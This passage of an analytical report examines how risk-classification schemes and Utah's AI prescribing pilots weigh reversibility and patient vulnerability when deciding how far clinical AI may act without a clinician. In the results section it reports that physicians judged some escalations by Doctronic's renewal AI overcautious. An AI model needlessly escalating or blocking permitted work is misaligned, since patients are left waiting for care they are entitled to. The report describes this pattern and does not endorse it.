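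Companies may sell products that WHO does not recommend. Qure.ai says its product qXR has European certification for children aged 0 to 3, according to EATG's *AI tool regulatory cleared for early detection of TB in children*. A programme could therefore legally buy qXR for babies before independent studies show that it works well enough in them.

### The danger of second-class care

Critics of the access argument can accept that an imperfect AI is better than nothing and still object to offering it, because they question why the alternative is nothing. If a government has failed to train or pay enough clinicians, comparing AI with the resulting care treats that failure as unavoidable. One participant in PHTI's workshop spoke of a "declining status quo". As care gets worse, an AI system will look better by comparison even if it never improves, and the case for hiring clinicians may weaken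 because officials can say that patients are already being served.

PHTI reports that health systems with fewer resources may accept less evidence where the alternatives are clearly worse. Rich hospitals would then demand proof that an AI matches their clinicians, while poor clinics would use it without that proof. These decisions would create two standards of care, even if each decision was reasonable on its own.

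Medicine had a similar argument in the 1990s over HIV trials in poor countries. In 1994, a trial showed that the drug zidovudine could cut transmission from mothers to babies by about two-thirds, but the full course was too expensive for most poor countries. Researchers there tested a shorter course against a placebo. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997, Lurie and Wolfe objected that these trials withheld a proven treatment from women who lacked it only because they were poor. Varmus and Satcher, who headed two US health agencies, replied that the women would otherwise have received no treatment, and that comparison with a placebo would show clearly whether a course their countries could afford worked. The short course later halved transmission in Thailand. That result helped many families, but it does not settle whether the women in the placebo groups were treated fairly.

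Consent is also weaker protection when people have no alternative. A mother whose only options are an AI reading of her child's X-ray or no reading will sensibly accept the AI. Her agreement shows only that the offer is better than nothing. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can benefit both sides and still take unfair advantage of the weaker one. A company that gathers data from a poor district to improve a product it sells elsewhere could be making such a deal.

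People with the fewest alternatives may bear the risks of testing an AI system while being least able to report what went wrong. The Belmont Report's concern about choosing research subjects because they are convenient applies here. Missed cases are especially easy to overlook. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds for chest x-ray-based tuberculosis*, a study in Uganda, notes that few people with low scores get a confirmatory test, which makes the software's accuracy hard to estimate. If a programme tests only the people its software flags, it won't find out which patients the software missed, and one who dies at home months later may never appear in its figures.

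The Manila project shows how local shortages can affect the care people receive. Its staff first set the software to refer about as many people as radiologists had, then raised the threshold, partly to match the project's capacity. After the last increase, the share of people referred for testing fell from about 33% to below 25%. The share of people screened who were found to have TB fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Some of that fall may have had other causes, and the tests saved may have let the team reach more people. But a project in a richer district might have bought more tests instead of raising the threshold.

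These objections are strong reasons to set conditions on how a health system offers AI, but weaker reasons to withhold it. If the mother is refused an AI reading, she still has no radiologist, and her child may need treatment long before a government trains one. AI could plausibly become an excuse for neglect, but that is a prediction about budgets, and a similar objection could apply to community health workers or cheap generic drugs.

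### What each side would need to show

Anyone who wants to give an AI system more autonomy with vulnerable patients should show that it helps those patients more than their current care does, and more than other help the same money could buy. Results from healthier people or from adults are not enough, as the TB figures for children show. The programme also needs to check for missed cases, for example by giving laboratory tests to a random sample of the people the software clears.

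Those who want to withhold the system should show that its errors would do more harm than going without it, or that a better alternative will arrive soon enough to help the same patients. A child who has TB today is unlikely to benefit from an improvement that might come in ten years. Those who support the restriction should also say what evidence would persuade them to lift it, and who will collect that evidence.

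Researchers could feasibly collect that evidence for TB software in children. To estimate the detection rate to within about five percentage points, they would need around 380 confirmed cases. If 14% of the children had confirmed TB, as in the Brazilian study, researchers would need to test about 2,700, not many more than the nearly 1,900 in the analysis of the WHO charts. Researchers could run the software on X-rays that clinicians had already read, so no child's treatment would depend on it.

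## How do official and proposed schemes turn the two criteria into levels?

Regulators cannot study every patient a product might affect, so they sort software into a few levels of risk and attach duties to each level. The main schemes usually account for whether harm could be permanent, but most give little weight to how vulnerable the patients are. In most schemes, the levels also determine how closely a product is checked, but not what it may do without a clinician's approval.

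### The medical device regulators' grid

The best-known grid comes from *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Developers use the grid to place a product on two scales.

One scale is the patient's condition (critical, serious or non-serious). The other is how much the software's information matters to a decision. Software *treats or diagnoses* if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It *drives clinical management* if its output guides the next step, for instance by helping a clinician use a drug safely. It *informs* if its output will not trigger any action in the near term. The two ratings together determine a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

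| State of the condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in Category IV. If it only supplies pictures and measurements to supplement what a clinician already uses, it is in Category III. The columns partly reflect autonomy, because the clinician's judgement counts for more in columns further to the right. But they describe what the information is for, and a developer can choose a column without saying whether anyone must approve an action.

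The row definitions include permanent harm. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It is serious if timely action is important "to mitigate long term irreversible consequences". IMDRF adds that in a serious situation users normally have enough time to detect a wrong recommendation. This is close to a correction window, although IMDRF judges it by the disease rather than by who is watching the patient.

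Patient vulnerability also affects whether IMDRF classes a situation as serious or critical. One mark that separates a critical situation from a serious one is a target population that is "fragile with respect to the disease or condition", such as children or high-risk patients. IMDRF also moves a product from serious to critical if lay people will use it without support from specialists, which makes sense because they may be less able to spot an error.

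IMDRF applies these tests unevenly in its own examples. Software that diagnoses types of meningitis in children is in Category IV, partly because children are a fragile population. Yet Category I includes an app that detects a racing heart or signs of a chest infection in elderly patients with several chronic illnesses and alerts caregivers. IMDRF reasons that the information will not trigger near-term action and that the condition is not normally time-critical. Both points are doubtful, since there is little reason to alert a caregiver who will not act soon, and pneumonia can kill such a patient within days. If the developer counted these patients as fragile, the app would move to at least Category II.

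An insulin calculator for people with diabetes is in Category II, also on the grounds that the condition is not normally time-critical. But an insulin overdose is time-critical, so a scheme that rates the disease can fail to reflect how quickly the treatment does harm.

The category depends on the developer's statement of what the product is for. If the statement covers several conditions, the most serious one determines the category, which stops developers from hiding a dangerous use among safe ones. IMDRF also lists other influences on safety, including the benefit of the software's output compared with "baseline". The grid does not include this comparison, so a product gets the same category whether the patient would otherwise see a specialist or nobody.

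IMDRF says the grid is not a regulatory classification, so a category has no legal effect unless a country gives it one. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81, 2025) supplements the grid. It covers more kinds of software than the grid, including software built into hardware, and names "varied degrees of autonomy" as a source of distinct risks.

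N81 is also more precise about patients. IMDRF suggests that developers state whether the intended patients belong to "a fragile and/or vulnerable group", or to an overlap between groups, such as people of a certain age and sex who are at risk of a particular disease. Such overlaps are a step towards Luna's layers of vulnerability. But IMDRF says that N81 is meant to help developers describe products, and that it is neither guidance on classifying them nor a checklist. A developer could therefore describe its patients' vulnerability in detail without changing the product's category.

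### The European Union's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is legally binding and puts devices in four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). Developers can certify most class I software themselves, but an independent assessor called a notified body must examine products in the higher classes, most strictly in class III.

Under Rule 11 of the Regulation, software is normally in class IIa if people use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause "death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health".

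Rule 11 makes irreversibility a reason for stricter treatment in its own right. Read literally, it would put software in class III if a decision based on it might leave a patient with slight but permanent numbness in one finger, but only in class IIb if the decision might put the patient in intensive care for a month, with a full recovery. This is odd because permanence alone does not make a harm grave, as Sunstein showed with the example of the wisdom tooth.

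The words "may cause" also set no minimum probability. Almost any treatment decision could kill someone in unlucky circumstances, so a strict reader could put much medical software in class III. The EU's guidance on the rule avoids this by mapping IMDRF's grid onto the classes, so that only software that treats or diagnoses in a critical situation is in class III. Software that drives clinical management in a critical situation is in class IIb.

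Rule 11 does not mention vulnerable patients, and its wording does not distinguish software that acts alone from software whose advice a clinician must approve. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the rule so that less software would fall into the higher classes. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change.

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties. Under the 2026 amendments, AI-enabled medical devices remain subject to the Act's high-risk rules, so their developers must, among other things, make it possible for people to oversee the system. The Act does not specify which clinical actions need a clinician's approval in advance.

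### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government ties its levels to what a system may do alone. Its rules cover administrative decisions by federal bodies, such as whether to grant someone a benefit, not bedside care. They also apply when an official makes the final decision with a system's help, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

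The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that departments must fill in. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total. The department converts its total to a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I, 26 to 50% is Level II, 51 to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. Some questions concern how long a decision's effects will last and how reversible they are. Others concern vulnerability, such as whether the system serves disadvantaged groups or affects people with disabilities.

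The level then determines how much humans must be involved. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as of 2024, a system could make Level I and II decisions "without direct human involvement", but at Levels III and IV "the final decision must be made by a human". The directive also linked the levels to reversibility, saying that the effects of decisions would often be "reversible and brief" at Level I and "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV.

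An irreversible decision will not necessarily be placed at Level IV, although those descriptions suggest it will. The 20 questions about impact, including those on reversibility, health and rights, are worth at most 52 of the 169 points, or 31%. A decision with the worst possible answer to all 20 would be at Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. It would need about 34 more points, from questions on subjects such as data and system design, to reach the level at which a human must decide. Most real projects would score some points on those questions, but the questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than all the questions about impact.

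A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for consultation and safeguards may deduct 15% from its project's risk score, which can lower the project's level. A project with 95 points, for example, would drop from 56% (Level III) to 48% (Level II). It would then no longer need a human to make the final decision, even though that requirement is itself a safeguard.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that does not know whether it could reverse a decision's effects would therefore score the project as though they were easy to reverse. The economic argument for keeping options open under uncertainty supports a higher score.

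An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration, whereas the current page lists these among several factors. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the directive itself changed in June 2025.

Before that change, the Government of Canada consulted on a draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft would have named the "identity factors" of the people affected as a reason for a higher or lower level. That brings in vulnerability, though more as group membership than as a person's actual circumstances. The draft would also have required that people check the quality of Level I and II systems and be able to override them. In a hospital, the equivalent would be later review for the lower levels and prior approval for the higher ones.

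### A formula for drug development

In a newer proposal, *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) give each AI agent a score for autonomy and multiply it by factors for reversibility, transparency and patient impact. They designed the framework for drug development and clinical trials, where an agent might rank possible trial sites or suggest ways to recruit more participants. Several of them work for AstraZeneca, Nvidia or IQVIA, a company that runs trials. The 18 experts they interviewed said that a system should need more evidence as its risk rises, and named the same four factors as influences on risk.

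The autonomy score runs from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one that gives advice scores 5 or 6, and one that carries out pre-approved actions scores 7. An agent that plans its own steps towards a goal scores 8, and one that rewrites its own decision rules scores 10. The other factors have these values:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Reversibility | 1.0 if easy to reverse, 1.25 if partially reversible, 1.5 if difficult |
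| Transparency | 1.0 if transparent, 1.25 if partly explainable, 1.5 if less transparent and harder to contest |
| Patient impact | 1.0 if none is plausible, 1.25 if indirect, 1.5 if it affects eligibility, 3.0 for direct care or safety-critical action |

A result below 5 is low risk, 5 to under 10 is moderate, 10 to under 20 is high, 20 to under 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical. The category determines how much testing, documentation and monitoring an agent needs. In one of the framework's examples, an agent plans and runs studies of how common a disease is. It scores 8 for autonomy, its work is easy to redo and inspect, and it affects patients only indirectly. The result is 8 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 10, which is high risk.

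Burugupalli and colleagues define reversibility more usefully than the official schemes do. Their definition covers how easily someone can detect, correct and undo an error, so an error that nobody would notice counts as hard to reverse. They also rate an agent by what it could do if its controls failed. An agent with the login details to send prescriptions would count as able to send them, even if a clinician is supposed to sign each one.

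Whatever the formula gives, an agent that affects direct patient care must be rated at least very high risk, and it must be rated critical if its autonomy score is 7 or more. These minimums leave reversibility with almost no influence on the category of these agents. An agent that scores from 1 to 5 for autonomy will be very high risk regardless of its reversibility, because even the worst multipliers raise a score of 5 only to 33.75, which is too low to be critical. Among whole-number scores, reversibility can change the category only at 6, and then only if the agent also has the worst rating for transparency.

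That may be acceptable in drug development, where few agents treat patients directly. In a hospital, it would put an AI that renews acne cream in the same category as one that adjusts heart-failure drugs. The patient-impact factor records how directly the agent's work affects patients, not how vulnerable they are, so it gives the same value for a healthy volunteer as for someone in intensive care.

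### Four tiers for healthcare agents

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and proposed four tiers, based on how severe and direct the harm from an error could be. At R0, an error causes administrative trouble, such as a scheduling mistake. At R1, it may misinform a patient. At R2, it may influence a diagnosis or treatment plan, even if a clinician signs off. At R3, it may cause immediate harm through a direct intervention or in an emergency. The highest plausible harm determines the tier.

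Xu and colleagues write about both reversibility and vulnerability but include neither in these definitions. They found that high-risk or irreversible actions consistently needed human approval in the systems they reviewed. They call mental health one of the most sensitive areas because patients are vulnerable and a crisis is possible. Yet they put mental health agents at R1 to R2, the same as agents that write clinical notes, even though there can be far less time to correct an error in a suicidal crisis.

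The survey pairs the tiers with four levels of autonomy. At A0, an agent only makes suggestions. At A1, it prepares drafts that a human must approve. At A2, it can carry out limited actions but needs authorisation for sensitive ones. At A3, it completes tasks without step-by-step approval. Each level has minimum controls, which for A3 include real-time supervision, an immediate way to stop the agent and regular safety reviews.

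Xu and colleagues found no system operating at A3, but their search ended in October 2025, before Utah's acne pilot began. Their evidence also came mostly from laboratories, since only six of the studies were pilot deployments and six were prospective studies in live clinical settings.

### One prescription under four schemes

Suppose an AI system renews apixaban, a blood thinner, for a frail woman of 82 with an irregular heartbeat. Doctors normally halve the dose for someone over 80 who weighs 60 kg or less. She now weighs 58 kg, but her record still lists last year's weight of 63 kg, so the AI renews the full dose. That raises her risk of a bleed in the brain, which could be fatal or permanently disabling.

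Canada's scheme does not apply because this is bedside care. VITAL was not written for bedside care either, but its values for direct patient care show what its formula would give. The table compares an AI that sends the renewal itself with one that can only propose it.

| Scheme | AI sends the renewal | Clinician must approve it | Does her frailty change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDRF's grid | Category IV or III | Category III or II | Yes, if the developer says the product is for frail patients |
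| EU Rule 11 | Class III on the rule's wording | Class III on the rule's wording, but the guidance allows a lower class | Not on the rule's wording |
| VITAL | Critical | Very high | No |
| Xu and colleagues' tiers | R3 | R2 | No |

The woman's risk is the same either way, but the AI can fall into two categories on the grid because the category depends on how the developer describes the product. If the developer describes it as a product for frail patients, the situation is critical, so an AI that sends renewals is in Category IV. If the developer describes it as a product for adults with irregular heartbeats, the situation could count as serious, as it did for the insulin calculator, which would lower the category to III.

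A wrong renewal decision may cause death, so the wording of Rule 11 puts the software in class III whether or not a clinician approves the renewal. The EU's guidance, however, would allow class IIb for software that only drives clinical management in a critical situation.

Assuming the harm is difficult to reverse and the AI is partly explainable, an AI that sends the renewal has a VITAL autonomy score of 7 and a total of 7 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 3, or about 39, which is critical. If the AI cannot send prescriptions and only gives advice, its autonomy score falls to 5 and the total to about 28, which is very high. Both totals would be the same for a fit 55-year-old on the same drug.

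Her frailty could matter a great deal in the expected-harm comparison. She is more likely to bleed than a fit 55-year-old and less likely to recover, and if she lives alone, a bleed may go unnoticed for hours. Also, none of the four schemes lowers its rating if the alternative to letting the AI act is worse. If she cannot see a doctor before her tablets run out, an AI that refuses to renew them may leave her unprotected against a stroke.

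### Adding, multiplying and taking the worst

The schemes reach different answers partly because they combine their factors differently. A grid lets experts choose a result for each combination without a formula, but IMDRF's grid gives the same results as addition. Scoring each scale from 1 to 3, adding the two scores and subtracting 2 gives the category, except that the lowest cell counts as I instead of zero. The regulators have in effect treated one step in the state of the condition as equal to one step in the importance of the information, without explaining why.

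Adding up scores lets good answers on unrelated questions offset a terrible one, as in Canada's scheme. For example, well-organised data can offset irreversibility in the total, even though it doesn't make a decision easier to undo.

Setting the level by the worst factor alone avoids that. Rule 11 does this by basing the class on the gravest outcome, and Xu and colleagues' tiers and VITAL's floors work the same way. But this method misses risks that compound. In the earlier example of a vulnerable patient, a doubled error rate and doubled harm justified prior approval only in combination. The worst-factor method would treat a patient with one of these problems the same as a patient with both.

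Multiplication captures that effect, as in the expected-harm formula, but most scoring schemes multiply ranks, which show order and not the size of the differences. An autonomy score of 8 therefore means more autonomy than a score of 4, but not necessarily twice as much.

VITAL's formula can distort a result by letting a high autonomy score outweigh hard-to-reverse errors. Suppose a planning agent scores 8 for autonomy and an advisory agent scores 5. Both are transparent and affect patients indirectly, and both scores are multiplied by 1.25. Only the advisory agent's errors are hard to reverse, so its score is also multiplied by 1.5. The planning agent's total is 10 (8 × 1.25) and the advisory agent's is about 9.4 (5 × 1.5 × 1.25), which makes the planning agent look riskier.

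The ten steps of autonomy could be numbered from 6 to 15 instead of 1 to 10 and stay in the same order. The planning agent would then score 13 × 1.25, or 16.25, and the advisory agent would score 10 × 1.5 × 1.25, or 18.75. The advisory agent would now look riskier, although neither agent had changed.

Engineers also combine several criteria into one rating. A traditional method for analysing failures, which hospitals also use, rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings. A failure with the worst severity and ratings of 2 for the others scores 40, the same as a minor failure with a severity of 2 and ratings of 4 and 5. In 2019 the car industry's main handbook for this method replaced the product with a table that gives priority to severity. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that tables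 can also give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks, and that they can do worse than choosing at random when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

A hospital that adopted VITAL's multipliers unchanged could also badly underrate reversibility. Poor reversibility can raise a VITAL score by half at most, whereas in the earlier expected-harm example, a lower chance of correction made the average error more than 13 times as harmful. The example's numbers were invented, and Burugupalli and colleagues describe their multipliers as illustrative and invite organisations to set their own.

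Schemes use ranks because probabilities are hard to obtain, and a rank such as "difficult to reverse" may be better than a developer's confident guess that people will correct 95% of errors. Before relying on a scoring scheme, a hospital can test it by scoring, say, a dozen actions whose dangers its clinicians understand well and checking whether they would reject any part of the resulting order.

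### Scrutiny or permission?

The schemes' levels look similar, but a high rating in one can mean that a product needs more testing before use, while a high rating in another can mean that it must not act without a human.

| Scheme | What the level decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| IMDRF's grid | How regulators and developers describe a product's impact | None by itself |
| EU Rule 11 | How strictly an assessor examines the product before sale | Binding in the EU |
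| Canada's assessment | Whether a human must make the final decision, along with other safeguards | Mandatory for federal administrative decisions |
| VITAL | How much evidence, documentation and monitoring an agent needs | None |
| Xu and colleagues' tiers | The suggested minimum oversight at a given level of autonomy | None |

Only Canada's scheme sets a binding limit on autonomy, and it does not cover clinical care. A class III certificate shows that a product has passed the EU's most demanding examination for its stated purpose. The product's instructions may require a doctor to confirm each dose, but the class itself does not. A hospital that treats the certificate as permission to let the AI act alone would be assuming an approval that the assessors may never have considered.

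Most of these schemes are also hard to use for setting autonomy because they already count autonomy as part of the risk. An agent reaches R3 in Xu and colleagues' scheme partly because it intervenes directly, and it scores high in VITAL partly because it acts by itself. This explains why the survey's table, oddly, pairs the more autonomous levels with the higher risk tiers. A hospital that asked how much autonomy an R3 agent should have would be reasoning in a circle, because taking away the agent's power to act might make it R2.

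The hospital could instead choose the highest risk it will accept and find the most autonomy that stays within it. Under VITAL, a hospital that refused to run anything in the critical category would have to keep every agent in direct patient care below an autonomy score of 7. No AI could then renew a prescription by itself, whether for the blood thinner apixaban or for acne cream, because the floor gives both the same rating. To allow only the cream, the hospital would have to remove that floor and let reversibility and the patient's condition affect the rating.

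## How have the two criteria shaped AI systems that already act without a clinician?

Software comes closest to treating patients without a clinician in prescribing pilots in Utah, systems that read photographs of the eye or skin, and insulin pumps that set their own doses. The limits on these systems mostly fit the two criteria, but regulators and companies usually give other reasons for them, such as a drug's potential for misuse, missing test results or a lack of trials in a particular group.

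### Renewing long-term prescriptions

Utah's first pilot is with Doctronic, a New York company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the company's AI to authorise 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in their health. The software checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then renews the medicine or sends the request to a physician. It may not start a drug or change a dose.

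The agreement came with a list of 192 medicines, from vitamins to blood thinners. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot excludes pain management drugs, ADHD medicines and injectables, but the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and other ordinary painkillers. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) more exactly describes the excluded drugs as "commonly abused".

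Doctronic's proposal excludes controlled drugs to focus the pilot on medicines with low abuse potential and well-established safety. That is a different concern from reversibility. The AI may renew a blood thinner but not an ADHD stimulant, even though a single dose of the stimulant usually wears off within a day and a brain haemorrhage in someone taking a blood thinner may disable them for life. Federal law also restricts controlled drugs, and a state cannot waive it.

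The state's reason for its other exclusions is closer to a correction window. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that leaving out injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring removes many of the renewals in which missing information could lead to harm. But the list isn't consistent. It includes the thyroid hormone levothyroxine and the diabetes drug metformin, even though doctors normally order regular blood tests for patients on either. It also excludes insulin, as an injectable, but lets the AI renew glipizide and glimepiride, diabetes tablets that can also cause dangerously low blood sugar, especially in older people and those with weak kidneys.

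Vulnerability has almost no effect on who may use the service. The agreement sets no upper age limit and does not name pregnancy or frailty as a trigger for escalation. The list includes donepezil and memantine, which doctors prescribe mainly for dementia. Patients with dementia may be unable to report side effects accurately, and the AI's decision depends heavily on those reports.

The AI is supposed to gain autonomy in three phases. In the first, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a physician checks every renewal afterwards, and in the third, physicians review 5 to 10% each month. The original agreement ended the first phase after 250 patients in total. Officials now require 250 renewals for each group of medicines before that group can move to the second phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently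 Asked Questions*.

The new rule is an improvement, because 250 assorted renewals might include only a handful of blood thinners. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Even so, 250 is a small sample for detecting a rare danger. An error that occurs once in 500 renewals has about a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample.

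Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The study did not test renewals. In urgent care, the AI has to work out what is causing a new complaint, whereas for a renewal it has to judge whether a drug the patient has taken for months or years still suits them. A system could do well at the first task and still fail to ask whether a patient's kidney function has recently declined.

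### Results and objections

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. Of every 1,000 renewal requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and escalated about 280. Physicians agreed with about 655 of the recommended renewals. For the other 65, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They judged about 87 of the escalations overcautious.

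Agreement on recommended renewals was therefore 91%, well short of the 98% that Utah requires in its psychiatric pilot before oversight can be loosened. A physician who asks for a blood test has not necessarily found an error, so the 9% disagreement rate is probably far above the rate of harmful mistakes. State officials also told the medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is reassuring only if the reviewers are usually right.

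In the expected-harm comparison, whether physician approval is worthwhile depends on how serious those 65 cases were. If physicians stop 9% of recommended renewals and each approval carries a burden of 0.2 units, approval is worthwhile when the average stopped renewal would have done at least 2.2 units of harm. One serious, uncorrected harm of size 100 in every 45 stopped renewals would be enough, even if the rest were harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the disagreements so far carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But Doctronic supplied the risk ratings, and the office then had only two monthly reports.

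In April 2026, 11 of the state medical board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, arguing mainly that a physician still approved every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That addressed the worry about current patients but not about the later phases. Physicians were still checking every renewal in July, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian-language summary of an Associated Press report. January headlines about an AI that renewed prescriptions without doctors had therefore described a plan that had not yet been carried out.

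Some critics object that a chatbot cannot examine anyone. Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. A pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure before renewing the prescription, but Doctronic's AI cannot. State officials partly accept this objection in their memorandum, where they write that missing information matters most in managing long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

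Officials still decided not to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. The memorandum includes an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut many of them out. Officials also noted that Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. This is the access argument, with current practice as the point of comparison. Poor access to doctors is a form of vulnerability, and here it counts in favour of letting the AI act.

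The officials proposed tighter rules for the drugs whose harms are hardest to undo. They wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the drugs the AI could renew, and they have since removed both it and butalbital, a headache drug. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned surgery, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. The patient would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and up-to-date lab results.

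These rules might not help the 82-year-old woman in the earlier example, because the proposed questions are better at detecting harm that has begun than a dose that is about to cause it. She has lost weight and now needs half her usual dose of apixaban, but she has no bleeding yet, so she could truthfully answer no to every question. The physician might notice her weight at the 90-day visit, but she could have a haemorrhage before then.

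TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned that the pilot's growth could bring "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a product after its first approval without facing the same scrutiny again. She also thought the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. State officials have since told the company to withdraw terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice.

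The FDA has stayed out of the dispute. It declined to comment in January, saying the matter was outside its remit, and by July had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). So the main check on Doctronic is a state agreement that either side can end at any time, whereas the makers of the imaging and insulin systems had to satisfy a medical device regulator before selling them.

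### Psychiatric medicines

Legion Health's pilot covers only renewals of psychiatric prescriptions and has stricter limits. It excludes benzodiazepines, sleeping pills, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate and any drug that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring for safe renewal, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

Several of the excluded drugs can do lasting harm. Lithium is toxic at doses not far above the effective one and can damage the kidneys, and valproate can cause birth defects. But the stated reason for the exclusion is the need for tests, which clinicians use to detect harm while there is still time to act.

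Legion's escalation triggers, such as suicidality, mania and pregnancy, are the clearest use of vulnerability as a criterion in any of the pilots. They depend on the patient's present state rather than a diagnosis, much as the layered account recommends. Officials also argued for the pilot on grounds of access, since up to 500,000 people in Utah lack adequate mental health care, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

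Utah's rules for the same drugs differ between companies, however. Doctronic's list also includes common antidepressants such as sertraline, and nortriptyline, an older one that is much more dangerous in overdose. Its agreement refers to clinical complexity and safety concerns in general terms but does not mention suicidality. Doctronic's questions about symptoms may still reveal the risk, but whether a suicidal patient has explicit protection depends on which company she uses. The AI may also renew up to 90 days of tablets at once.

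### A first prescription for acne

In October 2026, Utah approved an acne pilot that goes further than prescription renewals. It lets Nolla Health's AI diagnose the condition and start treatment, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Starting a drug is riskier than renewing one because no clinician has chosen it and the patient's reaction to it is unknown.

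Acne tests both criteria because the same diagnosis can lead to a prescription whose effects are easily reversed or to one that can cause permanent harm. Most treatments are creams whose side effects fade after the patient stops using them. But isotretinoin, a capsule for severe acne, causes birth defects in roughly 20 to 35% of babies exposed to it in the womb. US patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests to get it.

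Utah allows Nolla's AI to choose only from approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, any other oral drug for acne or any hormonal treatment. It must also turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has organ damage or another reason to avoid the drugs.

Isotretinoin can cause grave and permanent harm in pregnancy, and barring the AI from prescribing it is a more dependable safeguard than excluding pregnant patients. That exclusion works only if a patient knows she is pregnant and says so, while the limit on the drug protects her even if she doesn't know, because the AI cannot prescribe it to anyone.

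The limits on patients are probably broader than safety requires. Doctors commonly regard azelaic acid as safe in pregnancy, so excluding pregnant women denies them a suitable cream along with the unsuitable ones. The age limit excludes more patients, since acne is most common in teenagers. The state groups these patients with others who fall outside "safe parameters" and does not explain each exclusion.

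State officials do, however, cite reversibility as a general reason for their decisions on what to test. In the FAQ they write that "the harder that harm is to undo, the less willing we are" to allow a pilot, and they say the same about larger harms. This is the plainest endorsement of the criterion from any of Utah's regulators, though Doctronic's list shows that the officials do not always follow it.

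According to the state's FAQ, two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage of Nolla's review. For the next stage, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes daily physician reviews for 500 patients, while the state describes weekly ones. To reach that stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any case that its exclusion rules should have stopped. The second condition is a sensible addition because it singles out errors such as a missed pregnancy.

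According to Nolla's own figures, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, which is barely above the state's threshold. The state can also quickly withdraw the AI's autonomy. After any severe adverse event, physicians must immediately resume reviewing every prescription, which is only practical if the company keeps enough of them on call.

Two more pilots have approval but had not begun by early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor problems in women. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment.

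### Screening for diabetic eye disease

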